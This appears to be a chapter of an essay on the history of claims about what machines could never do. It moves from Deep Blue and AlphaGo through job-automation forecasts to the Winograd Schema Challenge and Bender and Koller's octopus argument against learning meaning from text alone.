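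Shannon had described this approach in 1950 and thought it too slow to be practical. He thought a more selective program that examined only promising moves would work better.

Kasparov beat an early version of Deep Blue 4 to 2 in Philadelphia in 1996. The rematch in New York in May 1997 also lasted six games. Kasparov won the first by playing quietly and indirectly, because computers were known to play without long-term plans. In the second, he offered a pawn, expecting the machine to take it, but Deep Blue continued its attack instead. Kasparov was shaken and resigned, and the next day people following on the internet showed that he could have drawn. He suspected that a person had intervened, though there was no real evidence. Three draws followed. In the last game he made a mistake in the opening and resigned after 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

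Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov were enough to refute the claim that only a generally intelligent machine could beat a world champion. They do not show that Deep Blue was much stronger than Kasparov, because they were few and included a resignation in a drawable position and a blunder in the opening. The second game also shows how easily even an expert can see a plan behind a machine's moves. Gonçalves points out that Turing had noticed this much earlier, when he wrote that playing such a machine feels like "pitting one's wits against something alive".

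In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis called Hofstadter's speculation thoroughly disproved, because Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone while knowing "astonishingly little about chess". It could not answer a question about what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Hofstadter's book is largely about the ability to step outside a system and reason about it, and Davis believed Kasparov had won in 1996 by doing this, finding the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them. Kasparov tried the same approach in 1997 and lost. Davis had allowed for a loss and said the power to abstract would still matter enormously. That may well be true, but after 1997 chess matches could no longer be used to prove it.

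### Go and AlphaGo

After Deep Blue, many people cited Go as a game beyond computers. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat people at it. There were good reasons to expect a long wait. Players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and a typical position allows about 250 legal moves. At Deep Blue's speed, looking six moves ahead without any shortcuts would take about two weeks. The resulting positions are also harder to score than in chess, where counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. No such simple count works in the middle of a Go game.

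Less than 19 years later, in March 2016, a program called AlphaGo from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one.

AlphaGo also searched ahead, but two kinds of neural network made the search manageable. The first learned from records of strong players' games to predict which move such a player would make next. DeepMind then improved it by having versions of it play one another and strengthening the choices that led to wins. The second learned from these practice games to estimate each side's chance of winning from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used the first to pick a few moves worth exploring, then evaluated the resulting positions with the second and with quick simulated games played to the end. It spent more time on the lines that were going well and played the move it had explored most.

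In his 1965 table, Dreyfus wrote that games such as chess and Go call for "global intuition and detailed counting out". AlphaGo's design looks similar. The network responds to the whole board and picks out a few promising moves without working through the alternatives, and then the search does the counting. Whether or not this is intuition in the human sense, it did the job for which Dreyfus thought intuition was needed, and did so on digital computers. His account fits AlphaGo better than Deep Blue, which relied much more on counting.

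The best-known moment of the match was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. According to the first-hand accounts in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the move broke conventions that Go players learn from a very young age, and some players thought the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the games from London, did not fully grasp how unexpected the move was until he saw the articles and T-shirts about it.

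The players later studied what the programs did and adopted some of it, which is better evidence of originality than their surprise. *AI Finds A Way* describes how AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without records of human games, found new variations of the standard corner sequences, which people had refined over thousands of years. Some are now normal in top-level competitions. The program had gone beyond what people knew how to teach it, and players learned from it, which comes close to what Lovelace said the Analytical Engine could not do.

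### People's methods and other methods

Simon and Dreyfus disagreed bitterly, but both expected champion-level chess to depend on whatever chess masters do. Simon thought masters use heuristics, so a program with those heuristics would soon win. Dreyfus thought a program would not win soon without the fringe consciousness he believed masters use. Hofstadter and Kasparov went further and thought champion-level play required the whole of human intelligence.

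Dreyfus was largely right about human players. Hoekenga describes a 1938 study in which the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud. Grandmasters went straight to the best moves, though they analysed no more possibilities than players just below master level. The psychologist Neil Charness later followed one player for nine years, from weak amateur to leading Canadian master, and found that the player searched no more extensively at the end than at the beginning but had learned many more positions and strategies.

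Deep Blue won with a method that human players do not use. Dreyfus had evidence in 1965 that such a method might work. He noted that Newell, Shaw and Simon's logic program, which imitated human rules of thumb, had proved 38 of 52 theorems, while a program by Hao Wang that did not imitate them had proved all 52 in under five minutes. He also observed that programs without heuristics had done at least as well wherever the two approaches had been compared, including in chess. He used this to embarrass Simon but did not consider what it meant for his own forecast once computers became much faster.

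Human methods can still matter, and AlphaGo began by learning from human games. A shortcut in chess also does not guarantee one for every other task, and some things that people do without effort, such as walking or seeing, turned out to be harder for machines than chess (known as Moravec's paradox). But anyone who claims that a machine cannot do a task because it lacks some human faculty has to show that no other method would work, not just describe how people do the task.

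### The AI effect

After a computer won at chess, many people decided that chess did not require intelligence after all. Gonçalves defines the AI effect as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then to reclassify it.

The term covers two things, one of which concerns the label "AI". The historian Pamela McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Hofstadter's 1979 book quotes a shorter version from the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Software that recognises speech or printed letters was once a central goal of AI, and engineers now treat it as ordinary technology. This relabelling may be unfair to AI researchers when they apply for funding, but it does not mean anyone has changed their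 mind about what intelligence is.

The other concerns the status of the ability itself, and this effect is older than AI. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) cites psychologists who say the spread of calculating machines made numerical calculation much less prominent in intelligence tests than it had been in tests such as Thurstone's of 1938. The paper attributes this to people reserving the word "intelligent" for what is exceptional. When a cheap machine lets everybody calculate, calculating well is no longer exceptional, so people stop calling it intelligent.

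The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, people quickly began to talk about what AI still couldn't do. In 2023 they published experiments on a related reaction. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they drew up a list of 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. A survey of 200 people supported the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

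In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In another experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Further experiments checked whether people were only reacting to anything human-like, or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

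The researchers had also expected people to play down the attributes that AI shares. Participants who read about AI did consider other abilities more essential to being human, but they considered logic just as essential as the other participants did. This differs from the usual account of the AI effect, in which an ability loses its status when a machine acquires it. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin compare their finding to the way pocket calculators made mental algebra irrelevant as a sign of true intelligence. The comparison doesn't fit well, because logic kept its status in their study.

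The experiments also measured views about what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone can believe that love matters more to being human than logic does and still think a machine that reasons well is intelligent. Participants gave their ratings just after reading, in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, so the experiments do not show whether the effect lasts or whether regular chatbot users react the same way. Some later evidence suggests a different reaction. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the developmental psychologist pilyoung summarises a study in which people exposed to ChatGPT began to question whether the human mind is unique, both in what it can do and in its capacity to feel.

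### When moving the goalposts is reasonable

Critics of the AI effect usually describe it as moving the goalposts, which suggests bad faith. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) offers a kinder reading, in which people revise their tests because they have come to understand intelligence better.

Chess fits this reading well. It once seemed reasonable to treat skill at chess as a sign of general ability, because every strong player anyone had met could also hold a conversation. Shannon considered good chess a hallmark of intellect, and hoped in 1949 that work on computer chess would help solve other problems "of greater significance". Then Deep Blue played better than any person, though it could not explain what checkmate is. People learned from this that skill at chess can exist without other abilities. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov,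 Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He did not think less of Kasparov, and compared the machine to an aircraft, which flies without flapping its wings.

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* also considers the complaint that such machines use brute force, and replies that evolution shaped the human brain by brute force too. The complaint is still partly right, because the brain can learn chess, cook dinner and comfort a child, whereas Deep Blue's search could only choose chess moves. *Learning to Play* describes this as a difference in breadth, with human intelligence solving many problems and an AI program solving only one. This was true of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, but it isn't true of language models, which attempt almost any task that people can put into words.

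A critic can have honest reasons to change the test for intelligence after a machine passes it. People should be able to check the reason, as they can with Davis's list of questions about chess that Deep Blue could not answer. The reason should also apply to humans, because a critic who dismisses a machine for relying on memorised openings must also dismiss grandmasters, who memorise thousands of them.

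People who change their test for intelligence should also give up the conclusions they based on the old one. Kasparov's 1989 remark implied that a computer good enough to beat him could also write plays. After Deep Blue beat him in 1997, it was more sensible to drop that assumption than to believe that Deep Blue could write plays. But his confidence about chess had rested on the same assumption, so anyone who now claims that poetry or conversation requires a full human mind needs a better argument than he had. Hofstadter went through this twice, the second time with language models. In a 2023 interview he said that their progress, which he had not expected, was making some of his core beliefs about the mind collapse.

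## Predicting which jobs machines could not do, 2003 to 2026

Hubert Dreyfus had sorted areas of intelligent activity by whether digital computers could master them. In 2003 three American economists divided paid work in a similar way. They wanted to explain why industries that bought computers also hired more college graduates, but their division, and later ones like it, soon became a guide to which jobs were safe from machines.

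### Routine and non-routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. They took the idea from Michael Polanyi, one of the critics Turing had answered, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a driver cannot teach someone to drive by explaining the theory of the car.

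| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and dealing with people | Record-keeping, calculation, bank-teller service. Computers replace workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers make little difference. |

Their model expresses this as a formula for total output, Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula adds R and C together, computing can replace routine labour one for one, and routine workers cannot earn more than the computing that would replace them costs. The formula multiplies the R + C term by the N term, so non-routine labour becomes more valuable as computing gets cheaper and C grows. If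 β is one half, doubling R + C raises what an extra hour of non-routine work produces by about 41 percent.

The model fitted the past well. On a scale where the average worker in 1960 scores 50, the average in 1998 was 62 for non-routine work with people, 59 for non-routine analysis and 44 for routine mental work. These shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest.

The division's value as a guide to the future depended on how people programmed computers at the time. Autor and colleagues were careful to write that non-routine mental tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", and noted that neural networks were under development but had so far played little part. They also warned that a machine need not do everything a worker does. A cash machine cannot check a signature or make polite conversation, but it replaced much of what tellers did.

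### A left turn across traffic

Levy and Murnane were less cautious a year later in their book *The New Division of Labor*. They described a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, who has to take in cars, lights, shopfronts and perhaps a policeman. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules behind the driver's behaviour. This view was reasonable in March 2004, when the best robot car in a US Defense Department race covered less than eight miles of a roughly 150-mile desert course with no oncoming traffic.

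In October 2010 Google announced that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles, some of them on busy Californian streets, with a trained driver ready to take over. This showed that software could handle ordinary traffic under supervision. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix a decade later, in 2020, and then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. Companies in China run similar services. The cars now make left turns with nobody at the wheel, but operators restrict them to areas they have prepared for, and no service covers every road in all weather.

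Levy and Murnane's 2004 argument failed because they treated explicit rules as the only way to program a car to drive. They were right that nobody would write down all the rules. Engineers instead collected vast amounts of data on what drivers do in city traffic and used it to predict what a person would do next, as Frey and Osborne explain in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*.

### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

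In a 2013 Oxford working paper, *The Future of Employment*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne proposed a new boundary between what machines could and could not do. Machines could now learn from data, so Frey and Osborne asked which abilities would still be difficult to automate.

They took 702 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what workers do. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 of these by hand, choosing only occupations they felt confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

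Next, Frey and Osborne picked nine O\*NET measures to represent three "bottlenecks", or kinds of work they expected would be hard for machines. The last column of the table gives their opinion ten years later.

| Bottleneck | O\*NET measures | Revised view in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped or awkward positions | Still a bottleneck outside structured settings |
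| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts | AI can recombine existing ideas but not make conceptual leaps |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others | AI can take over many online exchanges but not relationships that people build in person |

Each occupation was now a point with nine coordinates. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier to score all 702 occupations from the 70 labels. The classifier fits a smooth function f, which takes similar values for occupations with similar measures, and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f)). An unlabelled occupation surrounded by occupations labelled 1 therefore gets a probability close to 1. They classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk, and these employed 47 percent of American workers.

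To check the method, they hid half of the labels, trained the classifier on the rest and found that it predicted the hidden ones well. This showed that the nine measures can be used to predict the workshop's opinions. It did not test whether those opinions were correct, since no machine attempted any of the jobs.

Many people took the 47 percent as a forecast of mass unemployment. The economic historian Aaron Benanav points out in Verso's *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* that this had not happened by 2020. That is weak evidence against the study, because Frey and Osborne estimated what was technically possible over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". The NZ Herald explains that such studies estimate how much work technology could take over if cost did not matter. A better objection is that people with the same job title do different things. A 2016 analysis for the OECD took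 account of this and found that only 9 percent of jobs were at high risk.

### What generative AI changed

In 2013 Frey and Osborne considered journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects to be at low risk of automation. They said this would hold "in the absence of major leaps". GPT-4 looked like one, and in 2023 they reassessed all three bottlenecks.

Frey and Osborne changed their minds most about social intelligence. They now thought that if people can do a task remotely, AI may be able to automate it. They expected call-centre operators and travel agents to disappear, and people who can win trust in person to become more valuable. The persuasion experiments of June 2026, in which AI beat champion debaters in typed conversations, fit the prediction about remote work but did not test whether people keep an advantage in person.

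In creative work, Frey and Osborne thought AI would produce sequels. If you want something entirely new, Frey asked in Fortune (2023), "what do you prompt it for?" It is hard to say what prompt would have led to Marcel Duchamp's exhibiting a urinal as art. But much creative work consists of sequels, and the 2013 study had rated that work as hard to automate too.

Some of the revised forecasts soon became outdated too. Frey and Osborne thought language models might already be near their upper limit, because developers were running out of text and might not pay for much more computing power. Developers did pay, and they found ways to improve models that did not depend on more text. Frey and Osborne also thought AI was less likely to spread in high-stakes work such as driving, since nobody can reverse a fatal accident. They mentioned robotaxi trials in San Francisco, where Waymo has since turned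 its trial into a commercial service.

Frey and Osborne's most useful argument is that machines can take over a job without doing it the way a worker does. Cities replaced lamplighters with electric lights, which at first had individual switches and were later controlled from substations. No robot had to carry a ladder or climb a lamppost, so someone who had gone through a lamplighter's tasks one by one would have concluded that the job was safe. They therefore think that counting the tasks a machine can do will give misleading estimates. This is also a problem for their own 2013 method, which scored occupations by the abilities that human workers use.

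Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, show how much such rankings depend on their date. They used language models to break 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small steps, grouped the steps by meaning, and compared the groups on several measures of exposure to AI. On their own scale from 0 to 1, physical work with tools scores lowest, with an average of 0.05, and planning and design scores highest, with an average of 0.50. Under Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores, physical work with tools ranks highest and planning and design ranks lowest. Across 618 occupations, those with more language work tended to have lower 2013 automation scores.

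Part of the reversal comes from a change in the meaning of automation, which included industrial machinery in 2013 but mostly means language models in recent measures, as Gao and Huang acknowledge. Language models also produced the ratings in both measures that score anything smaller than a whole occupation, so the study is stronger evidence of agreement among ratings than of what machines can do. Still, someone choosing between planning work and hands-on work with tools would have drawn opposite conclusions from the 2013 scores and the recent ones. The rest of the ranking has not reversed, but the old order is now a poor guide to the new one.

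### Moravec's paradox

Frey and Osborne left the oldest bottleneck in place. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing, grasping and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had a long time to refine these skills. They seem easy because they take no conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it slowly and badly, so it is comparatively easy for a machine to match them.

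This explains why Simon and other early researchers, who had programs for logic and checkers, wrongly assumed that vision and common sense would follow. Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, joked that they had equated intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging".

But how long humans have had a skill is a poor guide to when machines acquire it. People recognised faces and voices long before they could write, yet software did both well years before it could write a decent essay. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and does not predict which ones will be hard. Few people publish papers on tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, or hopeless for both, so most of the attention goes to tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

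Another explanation for robots' limited dexterity is a lack of data. The internet holds an enormous amount of text and pictures, but hardly any record of how hard a hand presses on a toothpaste tube. The toothpaste-squeezing job in China exists to produce such records. If missing data is the main obstacle, dexterity should improve quickly as these records accumulate. If the evolutionary explanation is right, robots may need more than imitation. Both explanations could be partly true, and the evidence so far does not distinguish between them.

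Kalamova reports that experts consulted by the OECD similarly thought AI had difficulty with intricate manual tasks, handling parts of the human body, and unpredictable settings. Some of the experts found the task descriptions ambiguous, so their ratings are only a rough guide. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, likewise finds maintenance, agriculture and construction least exposed to AI and management among the most exposed. But he built Moravec's paradox into the scoring, so the index cannot confirm it.

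By 2026 the part of the prediction about mobility had weakened considerably. Cars drive themselves through cities, and a humanoid robot has run 100 metres faster than any person. Robot hands are further behind. The home robot NEO still relies on remote human operators for some chores. Gao and Huang write that a language model can schedule a plumber's visit, talk to the customer and write the invoice, but "no deployed system can crawl under the sink".

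Robots do better when someone rearranges their surroundings. Amazon puts stickers on warehouse floors to guide its robots, and builders can move work from the site to a factory by using prefabricated parts. Autor and colleagues note that Simon made this point in 1960, when he described controlling the environment as a substitute for flexibility. Plumbing may not stay beyond robots forever, since someone could design pipes that a robot can replace. But millions of old houses have pipes that weren't designed that way, and working on those would take the dexterity Moravec thought robots lacked.

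### Radiologists and other forecasts that came too early

Autor and colleagues had listed medical diagnosis among the tasks that computers would help workers do without replacing them. But in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

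The ten years have now passed, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic had more than 400, up 55 percent since the forecast, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton's correction matters because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Gao and Huang observe that software may be able to read a chest X-ray without being able to discuss the findings with a surgical team. Even software that reads certain images better than a radiologist would not justify closing the training programmes. Hinton had generalised from one task to a whole profession, which is the reverse of Kasparov's error in thinking that a machine could not master chess unless it could do everything else.

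Predictions about self-driving cars were also too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Until 2020, a truck driver deciding whether to stay in the job would have done better to rely on Levy and Murnane's left-turn example than on Brin's or Musk's predictions.

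However, a forecast can miss its date and still have value. Brooks (1988) mocked two old predictions in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine. One was Edmund Berkeley's suggestion in 1949 that machines would work as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. The other was a Stanford professor's supposed claim in 1962 that people would soon converse with neural networks in English instead of programming. When Brooks reread the column in 2025, he noted that machines now take dictation, translate and write programs on request. He also checked the professor's paper and admitted he had exaggerated it.

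He still thinks the predictions were unwarranted at the time. Berkeley had based his on how fast the computers of 1949 could multiply, and the professor's next machine was to have about 1,500 adjustable weights, less than a billionth of the number today's language models needed. Both men were right about where computing was heading but had no way of knowing how long it would take. Brooks now sees generative AI and humanoid robots as the latest hype, and his doubts may again hold for a few years but prove wrong over the next forty.

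### The EPOCH list

Much current advice to workers starts instead from what people are good at. The best-known example from researchers is EPOCH, a list of human abilities by Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of the MIT Sloan School of Management. The letters stand for empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. Each also covers related abilities, such as ethics under opinion and leadership under hope.

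In *The Limits of AI in Financial Services*, Loaiza and Rigobon (2025) ask "what capabilities will AI never be able to substitute". MIT Sloan (2025) announced five capabilities that "AI cannot recreate", but in the next sentence said that AI "struggles to replicate" them. The second claim is far weaker, because AI may later do well what it struggles to do now.

Loaiza and Rigobon base their argument for "never" on mathematics. They describe all modern AI as function approximation, or fitting a complicated relationship by combining many simple ones. They say this works badly in five situations: when there is little data, when the model has to go far beyond its training data, when several answers are acceptable, when the goal is a relationship and not an answer, and when people act on beliefs that the statistics do not support. They then looked for human abilities that help in those situations.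 Interviews with experts also shaped the five groups of abilities, according to extracts from the original paper in *How humans and AI can complement each other in the workplace* (2025).

"Never" does not follow from the point about approximation. Having little data is a problem for any learner that starts from nothing. People can learn from a few examples because they draw on a lifetime of other experience, and a language model also draws on what it learned from an enormous amount of text. Rigobon now seems to allow for this. His slides, *The EPOCH of AI* (Rigobon, 2026), list a technical counterpart for each of the five problems, such as built-in assumptions for small data and alignment training for questions with several justifiable answers. He marks most of them as "externally imposed", meaning that people have to supply the limits or values. That is true, but human professionals also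 get many of their rules from outside.

Loaiza and Rigobon's examples are often about something other than what AI can do. In one, a search engine tells someone with a painful arm that it is bone cancer and the arm must be amputated. Most people would see a doctor, have tests and get a second opinion before acting on this, even though the search engine was correct. They conclude that trust depends on the process and not the answer. They may be right about trust, but the search engine got the diagnosis right, so the example cannot show that AI is unable to make one. The example also favors the doctors, because they ordered tests and the search engine did not.

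To apply the list, Loaiza and Rigobon grouped about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 750 clusters. According to MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI’s shortcomings*, they scored each cluster on its risk of automation, its potential for augmentation (help that makes workers more productive) and how far it depends on the five capabilities (the EPOCH score). They compared these scores with changes in US employment from 2016 to 2024. All five EPOCH groups were associated with employment growth, and hope had the strongest association.

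This is evidence about the labour market, and only indirectly about AI. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so most of the growth came before chatbots could have affected it. Demand for nurses, psychologists and childcare workers can grow for reasons unrelated to what software can do, such as an ageing population. Potential for augmentation was associated with falling employment, which counts against the common advice that workers are safe if AI helps them. MIT Sloan explains that a firm whose workers produce more may not need to hire.

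Loaiza and Rigobon also cite bank tellers, whose numbers rose after cash machines arrived because tellers moved on to other services. But the number of US tellers has fallen since about 2010, as customers switched to online and mobile banking.

Downes, an education writer, finds it odd that the EPOCH list leaves out personal experience, which he considers probably the most important thing people contribute. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, makes experience the basis of a "permanent human domain". He argues that the text used to train AI contains no first-personal experience, and that this gives people an advantage in some tasks. In his economic model, they keep that advantage however cheap computing becomes. The result depends on the assumption that computing cannot make up for the missing experience. It also leaves open which tasks require having the experience and which require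 only knowing what people say about it.

### The Associated Press list and "durable skills"

In June 2026, the Associated Press published a list of five skills to cultivate, which appeared on ABC News in *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts* (2026). The agency's reporter collected the views of people who study or advise employers and chose the five skills, which include reading body language, showing empathy and building relationships. The list involved no mathematics, and nobody compared people and AI on any of the skills.

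Maria Flynn, who runs the employment nonprofit Jobs for the Future, calls such abilities "durable skills" because they keep their value when technology changes. Her evidence is that employers ask for them, even in advertisements for IT support. This is useful to someone looking for work, but it does not show that machines lack these skills. Employers may want communication skills because AI lacks them, because AI now does more of the technical work and communication is what remains, or because they have always wanted them.

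Colleen Adler of the consulting firm Gartner says in an ABC News article that AI's tone does not yet mimic human connection, though she adds that this could change. Studies of how people rate AI's empathy are directly relevant to her claim.

Marco Iansiti, who also gave the example of the trusted salesperson, describes a nurse who was a godsend when he was in hospital, and says he would not have let a robot do the same thing. His preference would matter even if the robot were just as skilled, and many patients surely share it. Whether it protects nurses' jobs depends on the hospitals, which pay the nurses and may not ask patients which they prefer.

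## Language, common sense and unfamiliar problems, 2011 to 2026

People who listed durable human skills did not test machines on them, but researchers who study language and reasoning have often built tests that they expected machines to fail for a long time. Machines passed several of these tests within a few years, and researchers then argued about whether the machines had acquired the abilities being tested or had found a way to pass without them.

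### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, proposed an alternative to Turing's imitation game. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, objected that a machine can only win Turing's game by lying about itself, for instance about its height or its parents. A program can also dodge hard questions with jokes and small talk. They preferred multiple-choice questions that any English speaker would find obvious. Their best-known example is a pair of sentences:

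- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, though only one word has changed. Levesque and his co-authors called this kind of pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar one in 1972. In Winograd's pair, councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one sentence and advocated it in the other.

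A test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the last noun will be right about half the time. The designers also tried to remove clues that come from word associations. They rejected a pair in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant, and another because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

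Without those clues, they thought that even a huge collection of text would not help a program much. "Big" and "small" appear in similar contexts, so counting which words occur together should not reveal which object is meant. They considered it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words could switch the answer in Winograd's example. A program would need background knowledge, such as the fact that an object must be smaller than its container.

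For several years the results supported them. Six programs entered a contest in 2016, and the best answered 58 percent of the questions correctly. The contest's official page records that nobody won a prize. Scores then rose quickly, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022). The table shows results on a standard set of 273 sentences. People scored about 92 percent on roughly half of that set.

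| System | Year | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules and web searches | 2018 | 57.1% |
| Language models built for the task | 2018 | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, with extra training on similar sentences | 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, with extra training on thousands of similar sentences | 2019 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3, without extra training | 2020 | 88.3% |

A language model can answer such a question by calculating how probable the sentence is with "the trophy" in place of "it", doing the same with "the suitcase", and picking the more probable version. It has learned from ordinary text to assign the sensible version a higher probability, so nobody has to give it a rule about containers.

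Some of the success came from flaws in the test. In 37 of the 273 sentences, word associations give the answer away. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the question is what has to be repaired. The sentences had also been on the web for years, so they could have been in the models' training data. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites studies in which models did worse after researchers changed a sentence's tense or replaced a word with a synonym.

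But these flaws cannot explain everything. Another benchmark took its test questions from Winograd schemas that the designers had never released, and by mid-2019 a system had answered 89 percent of them correctly.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the original designers, accept that language models have beaten the challenge but deny that this shows common sense. The designers had assumed that a system would need commonsense knowledge to resolve the pronouns, because people use it. Simon and Dreyfus made the same mistake about chess. The test was also narrow, with sentences that hardly touched on ethics, crafts such as knitting, or what one person believes about another person's beliefs. The designers had considered asking for explanations as well as answers, but saw no clear way to grade the explanations.

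Several people had warned them. In February 2011 Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess programs, wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher said a smart graduate student with enough resources could probably solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan, the lead author of the history, built one of the systems in the table as a graduate student.

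The models may still have had relevant knowledge. The original argument contrasted statistics with knowledge, but a system that learns statistics from enough text may also learn facts about size and containers. Kocijan and colleagues answer that a model might use such a fact only when resolving pronouns, which is a good reason to test the same fact in other settings, for example by asking how to pack a van. They recommend larger tasks of this kind with free-form answers, even though such answers are harder to mark.

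Their evidence that the larger problem remained unsolved is now partly out of date. They cited systems that chose the right noun but could not pick the right explanation for their choice. Today's chatbots explain the trophy sentence easily, but it is now one of the most discussed sentences in AI, so a good explanation of it proves very little.

### The octopus argument

The designers of the Winograd challenge doubted that statistics would be enough in practice. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) went further, claiming that learning meaning from text alone is impossible in principle. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, researchers had been arguing about the claim on Twitter since 2018, and the paper won an award at a leading conference on language technology.

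The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. They argue that a system that has only ever seen examples of e has nothing from which to learn i.

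They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is excellent at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what sticks or bears are.

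Bender and Koller argued that form alone does not provide meaning, as they define it. They also predicted what systems trained only on form would be unable to do, and some of these predictions were specific enough to check. In an appendix, they had GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, continue the text "Three plus five equals". The five continuations gave seven, six, ten, five and no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

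That prediction had already failed when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, Brown and colleagues had published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition. Given worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 solved all the two-digit additions in a test and about 80 percent of the three-digit ones. The researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so it had not simply memorised the answers. It could handle sums as simple as three plus five, but it had not learned to add in general, since it was right less than 10 percent of the time with five digits.

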